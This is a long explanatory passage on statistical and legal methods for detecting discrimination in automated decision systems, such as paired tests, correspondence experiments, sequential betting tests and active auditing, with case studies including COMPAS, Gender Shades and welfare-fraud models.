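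An investigator who knew the error rates could divide by 0.7 to recover the true gap, but only if the labelling errors were unrelated to the decisions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this with 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. They matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums by postcode, age and sex, then compared the racial gaps in premiums based on stated race with those based on inferred race. Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and of those labelled white, 86.1% were white. By the formula, the measured gap should be 60% of the true one. When Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of mixing the groups, they got 64%, a close match given that the data also included other groups.

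When Xin and colleagues ran the audit as a regulator would, however, the inferred labels overstated the gap by 29%. The method uses addresses, so it is more likely to mislabel white people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas. If insurers charge more in those areas, these residents raise the average premium of the group labelled Black. The overstatement persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment. An investigator who had divided by 0.6 to correct for mixing would have reported more than twice the true gap.

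In other data, the errors go the opposite way. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that inferred labels shrank the measured racial gap in loan approvals by 43%. The measured gap was about 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.3 for small-business loan applications made between 2017 and 2019 (*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025)). Because the errors can go either way, an investigator can't assume that a gap based on inferred labels is a cautious estimate. Facebook's criticism of its researchers' method is hard to judge for the same reason. The researchers inferred race from users' activity, and if the rules for disabling accounts responded to the same activity, errors in the inferred labels could have inflated or hidden the true disparity.

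### When the system changes during the investigation

Collecting enough decisions may take months, and the operator may change the system in the meantime. Suppose the lender's first model approves 60% of each group, and its replacement in June approves 30% of each. If two-thirds of group A applied before June but only one-third of group B did, the pooled approval rates are 50% and 40%, even though each model approved both groups at the same rate. Pooling can also hide harm. If the first model favours group A by ten percentage points and its replacement favours group B by ten, the pooled rates may show no gap.

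Analysing each version separately avoids this, but each version then needs its own 385 decisions per group, and the investigator has to know when the operator made the change. An update can also make a sound finding out of date. Facebook's researchers measured a 50% disparity under the rules they tested, but the modified rules might have had a larger disparity, a smaller one or none.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask when an audit can remain valid after the model is updated. In their framework, the operator gives the auditor a random sample of decisions and says which class of models it might switch to, such as all random forests of a certain kind. The auditor estimates the gap in approval rates between groups and looks for models in that class with the same gap. "Weak" auditing requires finding only one such model, while "strong" auditing requires finding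 all of them, so that the operator can switch to any of them without changing the audited gap.

The difficulty depends on the variety of models that the operator might adopt. For a finite set of *F* candidates, Ajarra and Basu show that weak auditing takes at most a number of decisions on the order of

$$\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8F}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidate models, a 5-point margin and 95% confidence, an audit needs about 86,000 decisions, whereas estimating the gap of one fixed model to within 5 points takes about 750 per group. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would take only about 58% more. For infinite classes, it depends on the SP dimension, which measures how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce. The SP dimension is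 never larger than the measure that determines how much data is needed to learn a model from the same class, so auditing the gap can be easier than reconstructing the model. If the class is unlimited in complexity, no sample is large enough.

These bounds cover worst cases, and real audits may need much less data. Ajarra and Basu tried their method on the COMPAS data and on student performance records, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, their estimates of the gap were off by about 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the students.

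Few outsiders could use the method today, because operators rarely tell journalists which models they might adopt next. Preserving the audited gap does not make a system fair, since if the old model had a ten-point gap, every approved replacement would have about the same one. The guarantee also depends on the applicant pool staying the same, but updates often coincide with a new market or a new kind of customer.

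### Who controls the proof

Investigators who can't get records voluntarily may try to get them through the courts. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found a recurring Catch-22 in which claimants need evidence to justify a request for access to a system, but the company holds that evidence. They call this the privatization of proof.

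The clearest numbers come from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular suspect. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a New Jersey case where the court did order disclosure, the defence could point to a flaw in a similar program, FST. An audit of FST's code had shown that the program ignored certain genetic data in a way that could overstate guilt, which its documentation had not revealed. The auditors had seen the code only because another court had ordered its release.

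Companies also argue that the system didn't make the decision. Two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it gave Black policyholders' claims more scrutiny. They cited a survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools, but said employees decided each claim individually. If a court accepts that argument, policyholders may have to sue one by one instead of as a group. That would weaken their statistical case, because no household files enough claims to show a disparity on its own.

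Sometimes the records no longer exist. In a Canadian immigration case, the government used a program that showed visa officers applicants' details in spreadsheets, and it deleted the spreadsheets every day.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and challengers usually lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They note that one can often substitute for another. For example, a claimant may not need a hiring model's code if the company allows enough test queries, or hands over logs and the means to analyse them.

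They propose that courts settle disputes over access in three steps. The court asks whether the claimant can't prove the case with the access they have, but could prove it with the company's. If so, it compares the requested access with a baseline, the minimum needed to reproduce the alleged harm. For a claim about biased hiring software, the baseline might be query access, information about how the employer uses the system, and a sample of applications. The request passes if

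$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to get equivalent access some other way, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the baseline is worth $200,000 to the claimant and exposes the company to an expected loss of $50,000, a ratio of 4. The claimant also wants the source code, which is worth $600,000 to it, but the company values the code at $20 million and sees a 5% chance of a leak. That makes the expected loss $1 million and the ratio 0.6, so the court would refuse the code and still grant the baseline. In the final step, the company can offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it would let the claimant prove the same thing. A company that can't accept any disclosure could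 instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from its refusal.

The test's weakness is that the company is the best source on its own risk and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it for whatever it most wants to hide. The guaranteed baseline limits the effect of exaggeration, because even a company that wins the comparison has to provide enough access to reproduce the alleged harm. But the test helps only people who have already sued, so it wouldn't have helped the journalists in Sweden.

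Routine supervision avoids the Catch-22 because the regulator doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing before it looks. US financial regulators can send examiners into a lender whether or not they suspect discrimination, and Black and colleagues found that these examinations were the main reason lenders tested their models. By contrast, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law acts almost entirely on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. Supervision also has gaps, since fair-lending law doesn't cover companies that only sell credit scores. After Black and colleagues' interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed liability for disparate impact (a neutral rule that harms one group more than others) from its main fair-lending regulation, though courts have consistently held that the underlying statute still forbids disparate impact.

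### What protects an insider

An employee with access to the logs can avoid all these disputes, at some personal risk. In the United States, legal protection depends on who suffered the discrimination and whom the employee tells. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to punish staff for opposing discrimination in employment. It would generally protect someone who objects that their company's hiring software rejects women, but not someone who objects to how a social network treats its users.

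The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 protects lenders' employees who report suspected violations of consumer finance law, including credit discrimination, to their employer or to a government authority. It doesn't list journalists as recipients. The change to the lending regulation may also make it harder for employees whose only evidence is a statistical gap to show that they reasonably believed the lender broke the law.

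Companies often treat models and logs as trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an employee who sends the same files to a newspaper.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers more kinds of discrimination because it protects workers who disclose a breach of any legal obligation, if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. It also gives the strongest protection to workers who go to their employer or a designated regulator, such as the ICO for data protection. Workers who go to the press have to meet stricter conditions, such as having already raised the matter or having good reason to fear retaliation from their employer.

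## How can investigators learn more from limited access?

Investigators may be able to query a system even without an insider, a court order or the operator's cooperation. They can then choose the test cases themselves, and a few hundred well-chosen ones can reveal a disparity that would take thousands of ordinary decisions to detect.

### Changing only the name

In a paired test, the investigator submits the same case twice, changing only the detail that signals the person's group. For example, the investigator might submit a loan application under a name common among white Americans, then again under a name common among Black Americans, with the same income, debts and address. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, only the name can explain a different decision.

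The investigator counts how many pairs flip in each direction. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which the system approves the white name and refuses the Black one, and *c* the share in which it does the opposite. The gap in approval rates is *b* − *c*, and the number of pairs needed for 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

If 3% of pairs flip against Black applicants and 1% flip in their favour, the gap is 2 percentage points and the investigator needs about 785 pairs to detect it. With two separate samples, detecting the same gap would take about 9,800 decisions from each group if the system approves about half of all applicants. The paired test therefore needs about 1,570 queries instead of 19,600 decisions.

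Loan decisions vary mostly because applicants differ in factors such as income and debt. Two separate samples never contain quite the same mix of people, which can easily hide a 2-point gap. Both applications in a pair have the same income and debts, so these factors cancel out. Only about 31 of the 785 pairs are flips, in which the two decisions differ. That is also the number of harms needed to detect a tripled risk. Each flip has a three-in-four chance of going against Black applicants. If 24 out of 32 flips went against them, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time if flips were equally likely to go either way.

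Some systems, including many built on chatbots, can give different answers to the same input. An investigator can measure this by submitting some applications twice without changes. Random flips go in both directions equally often, so they don't bias the gap, but they make it harder to detect. If random flips raised the flip rates from 3% and 1% to 8% and 6%, the test would need about 2,750 pairs.

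Investigators also need to vary the applications and names. Submitting one application under hundreds of names would show only how the system treats that application. If they use only one pair of names, the two names might also differ in the class or age they suggest.

### What a name swap can't detect

Some disparities don't depend on the name. A lender that decides by income alone can have a ten-point gap in approval rates if one group has lower incomes, but swapping the names on its applications would never change a decision. Swapping names also wouldn't reveal that a hiring model penalises a postcode or a career break. The investigator can change those features too, but people from every group have them, so a changed decision doesn't prove that the system is responding to group membership.

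The flip rate also depends on which applications the investigator writes. Suppose a model scores loan applicants out of 100, approves those with 60 or more, and deducts two points for a Black name. Only applicants who would otherwise score 60 or 61 get a different decision. Test applications that all score about 60 will produce many flips, while applications that all score 90 will produce none. Unless the test applications resemble real ones, the flip rate doesn't show how often real applicants lose a loan because of their names.

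Other systems have no simple signal to swap. For example, editing a photograph to change someone's apparent race would also change features that a face matcher uses to recognise the person.

### How many applications expose one employer?

Human recruiters may notice if the same résumé arrives under two names, so economists run correspondence experiments. They send fictitious applications to real employers and randomly assign each one a name that suggests the applicant's race, along with other details. The other details add noise but don't favour either race on average.

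These experiments usually measure discrimination across a whole job market. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, asked whether the experiments could also identify individual jobs that discriminate. Suppose an investigator sends two applications with white names and two with Black names, and the employer calls back only the two white applicants. An employer who ignored race and called back two people would have a one in six chance of choosing both white applicants, so this result is weak evidence against a single employer.

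The behaviour of other employers can strengthen it. An earlier version of the research, Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, works through an example from a well-known 2004 experiment. Among jobs that called back two of four applicants, at most 56% didn't discriminate, and 34% called back only the two white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the share of jobs with that pattern that didn't discriminate is at most

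$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{0.56}{0.34}\approx 0.27$$

In a more recent experiment, the upper limit was 15%, so at least 85% of such jobs discriminated. But when Kline and Walters fitted a simpler model to the same data, assuming that each job discriminates either to a fixed degree or not at all, the figure fell to 62%. The conclusion about one employer therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the others.

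Under that simpler model, about 17% of jobs discriminate against Black applicants. Kline and Walters estimate that sending ten applications to each job would detect 7% to 10% of those jobs, while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 jobs, an investigator would correctly flag 12 to 17 and wrongly flag fewer than two, so about nine in ten accusations would be right. The investigator would also miss more than 150 discriminating jobs, partly because many employers call back no applicants, which gives no evidence of discrimination. The 10% figure requires sending stronger résumés under Black names than under white ones, so that a preference for the white applicants is harder to explain without discrimination. Flagging every job with a p-value below 0.01 would produce many more accusations, most of them wrong.

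Investigators can learn much more about a large company by applying to many of its jobs. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They tried to sample 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send each job four applications with Black names and four with white names. Employers contacted 24% of applicants, and Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, allowing a false-discovery rate of 5%. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

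Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, the method left most of the 108 companies unflagged. If a company received the full 1,000 and the two races' applications were independent samples of 500, its racial gap would have to be about 7.5 percentage points, more than three times the average, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sending applications from both races to the same job reduces the noise, but not enough to detect a typical gap. The method flagged only one company for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women, partly because fewer companies seem to discriminate by sex, so a larger share of any findings would be false.

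A correspondence experiment tests the whole hiring process, both software and recruiters. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain the differences between companies. An investigator with direct query access to the software could test that conclusion.

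### Borrowing strength from related groups

Using other employers' behaviour to judge one employer is an example of borrowing strength, which means combining a group's own data with data from related groups. In a common version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own observed rate and the average of all the groups. The weight on the group's own rate is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

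where *s* is the standard error of that rate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. The less data a group has, the closer its estimate moves to the average.

Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 people in one subgroup. Across subgroups, the average approval rate is 50%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The observed rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it gets a weight of 0.27 and the average gets the rest, which makes the estimate 47.3%. The estimate's typical error is about 2.6 points instead of 4.9. To be that accurate using the observed rate alone, the investigator would need data on about 370 people instead of 100.

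This precision also introduces bias. If the lender's true approval rate for the subgroup is 40%, the method will on average report a gap of less than 3 points instead of 10. It assumes that such an extreme subgroup is rare, which is reasonable when estimating many subgroups but unhelpful to someone investigating a complaint about one of them. A group that is treated fairly can also look worse off than it is because the groups around it are treated badly. Singh and colleagues leave open how best to share information across groups in a fairness audit.

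Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, used the method to grade 97 companies from their experiment. They weighted a wrong ranking of two companies four times as heavily as a correct one, so they gave two companies different grades only if they were at least 80% sure which discriminated more. Using each company's own results and the overall distribution, they assigned three grades, which explained 19% of the variation in discrimination between companies. When they also took account of industry, they assigned four grades, which explained 47%, and the number of companies with the worst grade rose from two to five.

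The industry information made the ranking more accurate overall, with only about 5% of pairs of companies expected to be in the wrong order. But it also means two companies with identical results can get different grades because their competitors behaved differently. A regulator could reasonably use such grades to choose which companies to investigate. A journalist who names a company should also publish the estimate based on that company's results alone.

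### Checking after every decision

The sample sizes above assume that the investigator waits until the end to run the test, since repeated checks with an ordinary test raise the false-alarm rate. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) place the same kind of bet on a system's decisions that Dai and colleagues place on complaints, so an investigator can check after every decision without this problem.

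The investigator again starts with a stake of 1, and bets that the system favours group A. Each step compares one decision from each group, with *Y* equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal:

$$\text{new stake}=\text{old stake}\times\left(1+\lambda\,(Y_A-Y_B)\right)$$

The investigator chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing each result. With λ at 0.5, the stake grows by 50% if the system approves only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 50% if it approves only the applicant from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the system treats both groups equally, gains and losses cancel out on average, so the stake again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If more than one in 20 investigators of fair systems could reach 20 and stop, they would profit on average as a group, which is impossible with fair bets.

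A paired test with flip rates of about 3% and 1% might go like this:

| Pairs submitted | Flips against the group | Flips in its favour | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 13 | 3 | 24.3 |

The investigator can stop after 400 pairs and report a disparity at the 5% significance level. An ordinary one-sided test on those 16 flips would give a p-value of about 0.01, while the bet gives 1/24.3, or about 0.04. The bet gives a weaker result because it lets the investigator check the results at any time.

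This run was lucky. With these flip rates, the bet would need about 600 pairs on average, close to the 620 that a fixed one-sided test would need. The main advantage of the bet is that the investigator doesn't have to guess the size of the disparity correctly. If 6% of pairs flipped against the group instead of 3%, the same bet would need about 180 pairs on average. If the disparity is smaller than expected, the investigator can keep collecting data instead of being left with a study that is too small.

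A bet that is too large can lose almost the whole stake, and one that is too small makes the stake grow slowly. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with a bet of zero and adjusts its size and direction according to past results. They show that the time needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for an ordinary test. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies the same rule to several streams of data, each with its own stake.

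Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch of decisions without correction produced far too many false alarms. Making the threshold stricter for each new batch controlled false alarms but delayed the detection of unfairness. Betting kept false alarms at the intended level and was almost always the fastest method for a given false-alarm rate. It also detected the disparity when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, although it took longer. An investigator can therefore keep monitoring a system through updates, but opposite disparities in successive versions can cancel out, as they do in pooled approval rates.

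Investigators whose budget runs out before the stake reaches 20 can use a variant of the method. They draw one random number and declare a disparity with a probability equal to the stake divided by 20, so a stake of 12 gives a 60% chance. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, but few newspapers would want to explain that their finding depended on a random draw.

### Choosing the most informative queries

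Besides using betting to decide when to stop, an investigator can use active auditing to decide what to ask next. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, which could be any of 1,000 values. The auditor can submit an application with an income in the middle of the range. The answer rules out half of the values, and repeating this with the remaining values identifies the cut-off in about ten queries. If the auditor also knows the distribution of incomes in each group, they can then calculate the gap in approval rates. Random sampling would take about 750 decisions per group to estimate that gap to within 5 percentage points.

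*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to other kinds of model. The auditor starts with a class of models that the company might be using, such as all linear classifiers, and rules out those that don't match the answers the company's model has given so far. The auditor then finds the largest and smallest gaps between groups among the remaining models, and reports the midpoint when the two are close enough.

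The method requires investigators to know the class of models and the distribution of applicants. If the lender actually uses income and postcode together, the ten queries will produce a precise but wrong answer. Yan and Zhang's best method is also too slow to run in practice, so they propose a faster one that needs somewhat more queries.

A company could also change its model after the audit but keep the same answers to every case the auditor submitted. In one example, the auditor randomly checks half of the cases in one group, and the company can then change the gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points by altering its decisions on the other half. A safer set of queries would ensure that every model under consideration that gives the same answers also has a similar gap, but it may need to be larger.

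Large language models are too complex for this approach. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, instead train two smaller language models to imitate the answers the system has given so far. They push one towards the largest gap between groups that fits those answers and the other towards the smallest. They then submit to the system the texts on which the two models disagree most. They measure the gap as the difference between the groups' AUCs, the ranking measure that Borchers used for educational software.

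| System tested | Target error | Active auditing | Sampling within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a detector that the researchers trained to be severely biased. The saving was about fivefold for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, and it nearly disappeared at the looser target of 0.05. Meeting that target means little because the true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045. An auditor could have met it by reporting a gap of zero without submitting any queries.

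The query counts are based on when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, so a particular audit with that many queries may be less accurate. The queried texts aren't a random sample, so an auditor can't simply apply an ordinary significance test to the answers. Active auditing saves queries, but it doesn't help an investigator who lacks labelled data, because Hartmann and colleagues started with about 50,000 texts for which they already knew the right answers and the groups involved.

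### Showing that a fairer model is possible

An investigator who has established a disparity may still have to show that the operator could have avoided it. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, an employer can respond to proof of a disparity by showing that the practice serves a business need. The claimant then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need without unduly burdening the employer.

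For a large AI model, this could mean training a rival model without the employer's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating what such a model could achieve instead of building it. The paper measures fairness by the gap in selection rates, and performance by loss, a standard measure of prediction error. A curve called the Pareto frontier shows the lowest loss that a model of a given size can achieve at each gap. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, another model could match its performance with a smaller gap.

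Tracing the frontier normally requires training many models as large as the disputed one. Cen and colleagues derive an approximate formula for its shape:

$$\text{loss}\approx C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}+h(\Delta)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the number of training records and Δ is the gap between groups. The function *h* has three more constants, which determine the shape of the curve. Increasing the size of the model or its training data lowers the whole curve without changing that shape. A claimant can therefore train small models with different gaps, use them to estimate the seven constants (in principle, seven models are enough), and then enter the size of the employer's model and its training data into the formula.

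The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of *N* and *D*. The employer would have to supply most of this but wouldn't have to disclose the model. That is much less than claimants have usually asked for.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 simulated records. They trained models with 100 different strengths of fairness penalty, three times each, and compared the best results with the formula's predictions for several model sizes. The curves matched closely but not perfectly, even though the simulated data broke one of the formula's assumptions. The experiments varied model size but not the amount of training data, and used far more than seven models. They show that the approach can work in a controlled setting, but not how accurate it would be for a real hiring system.

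Many sets of constants fitted the same results about equally well, but they could give different predictions for a much larger model. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the small models a claimant trains will usually be worse than the best possible ones. But they also suggest that a claimant could choose a curve entirely below the observed results, which would make the method less conservative. An employer's expert could choose a higher curve and conclude that no better model exists. The researchers don't know whether courts would accept such an estimate as proof of an alternative. If not, they hope it could at least support a request for more access.

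Investigators can combine some of these methods, for example by betting on the results of paired tests. The savings in this table come from the examples above and would differ for other systems.

| Method | Access required | Saving | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Queries | 785 pairs instead of 9,800 decisions per group | Does the group signal itself change decisions? |
| Correspondence experiment | Ability to apply for jobs | Ten applications per job catch 7–10% of discriminating jobs with few false accusations | Which employers respond to the group signal? |
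| Borrowing strength | Results for many related groups | 100 people give the precision of about 370, with some bias | What is this group's rate likely to be, given the others? |
| Betting | A stream of decisions or queries | About 180 pairs instead of 620 when the disparity is larger than planned for | Is there enough evidence to stop? |
| Active auditing | Queries and a large labelled data set | 340 queries instead of 1,748 | How large is the gap in this data set? |
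| Scaling law | Test data, a little training data, and the sizes of the model and its training set | Small models instead of large ones | Could a fairer model perform as well? |

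## How have outside findings about AI disparities held up?

Someone with fuller records can check a finding about an AI system much as a health department checks a suspected cancer cluster. Goodman and colleagues collected 428 cancer cluster investigations and found that 13% of the suspected increases held up. There seems to be no equivalent tally for AI. The closest work is Bandy (2021), *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a systematic review that screened more than 500 articles and found 62 audits of public algorithms. It classifies the audits by the kind of problem they reported, such as discrimination or distortion, but doesn't check whether later data supported their findings.

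Legal records are incomplete. Chien and colleagues started with 88 results from two legal databases, added web and agency searches, and ended with 15 US enforcement actions. They think a complete list isn't feasible, because each agency keeps its own records and many state filings never reach a searchable archive. By May 2025, six of the 13 actions they describe in most detail had been settled, and one, the Apple Card inquiry, had ended without finding evidence of deliberate discrimination.

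A settlement usually stops a case before anyone tests the statistics in court. The insurer Allstate denied charging minority customers unfairly high premiums, but agreed in 2007 to adopt a new pricing algorithm. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as known shoplifters. One image in its database set off more than 900 alerts in five days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban. Both accusations may well be right, but neither had the kind of check that Goodman and colleagues counted.

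### A complaint that dissolved

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Other customers reported similar differences, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

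The public evidence was a few couples who had compared limits and been surprised. Suppose that both partners hold a card in 100,000 couples, and that 1% of those couples have a tenfold difference in limits for reasons unrelated to sex. The husband would have the higher limit in about 500 of those 1,000 couples. A news story could feature a few dozen of them even if there were no discrimination, and once the story was about sexism, the couples in which the wife had the higher limit would have little reason to write in.

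The regulator's report of March 2021 used data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York. If half of them were women, a sample of that size had a more than 80% chance of revealing a gap of half a percentage point in approval rates. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. It attributed some of the anger to the common belief that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. Lenders look at each person's own credit history, and someone who has only been an authorised user on a spouse's account may not have much of one.

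The claim that the bank treated women worse than men with similar credit records did not hold up. The regulator's regression couldn't show whether those records understate how reliably women repay. Coots and colleagues found that credit records did understate this at another lender, but they needed repayment data to detect it.

### Findings that survived better data

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Singh and colleagues cite the study as an audit that reported no uncertainty, but the omission hardly matters with a gap this large. By the usual sample-size formula, about 15 photographs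 per group would be enough to detect it, and the study had about 270 of darker-skinned women and 385 of lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
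|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved a great deal, while two it had not named had error rates close to those it had originally reported. This supports the paper's finding and the idea that publicity helped change the products, although the companies were not randomly chosen for publicity.

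IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own test on similar photographs. The second audit's 17% comes from 46 errors among 271 women, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement. The two tests probably differed in their photographs or in the software's confidence setting. Vendors can also improve on a known set of photographs without improving as much elsewhere. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and large gaps remain in face matching. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the top-performing system in March 2025 still wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

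The most thorough confirmation concerns an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A large hospital gave Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues records that outsiders rarely get, covering the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) reports that, at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

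The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The predictions were about equally accurate for both races, so a vendor that checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. An outsider with query access would also have missed the problem, because test queries return scores that don't show how ill patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

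The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, roughly 75 times as many as the hospital's. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a version that predicted both cost and illness, and the excess fell by 84%.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud checks. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired obtained the model and the records of 12,707 people it was trained on, and published their results in 2023. They could change one characteristic of a recipient and see how the model's score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch each raised the score.

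That experiment has no sampling error, because the model gives the same answer every time, and it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But it measures scores, and gives less evidence of how many innocent people the city investigated. The training records came from past investigations, so they don't represent recipients whom nobody had checked. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office criticised it, about two years before the detailed evidence came out.

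### Disputes that more data didn't settle

Hardly anyone disputes the gap ProPublica found in COMPAS scores. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, and matched them with later arrests. Among people who didn't reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). That gap is about 13 standard errors from zero. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure.

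Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data. ProPublica's reporters had applied a two-year cut-off to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, so they kept over 40% more reoffenders than they should have. This inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The 51% and 39% rates for Black and white defendants in the same data are probably too high for the same reason.

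Correcting the error, which had left too many reoffenders in the data, barely changes ProPublica's measure. That measure, the false-positive rate, is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend. Northpointe's measure, the share of people with high scores who went on to reoffend, falls. The disparity ProPublica found therefore remains in the corrected data, but more data can't determine which of the two measures a court should care about.

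In Amsterdam, the dispute was over whether a correction had worked. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer review using 15 characteristics that didn't include sex or nationality. The city's tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. Analysts reweighted the training records, and the gap nearly disappeared. But when the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and the city abandoned the project.

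A trial of that size is a weak test. If the applications had split evenly into two groups and the model had flagged a fifth of them, the smallest detectable gap in flag rates would have been about 6 percentage points. The rate of wrongful flags is based on even fewer cases, because it includes only people who had done nothing wrong. Some of the reversal could be due to chance. But the city had also adjusted the model using past investigations and then applied it to new applicants, and a correction that works for one population may not work for another.

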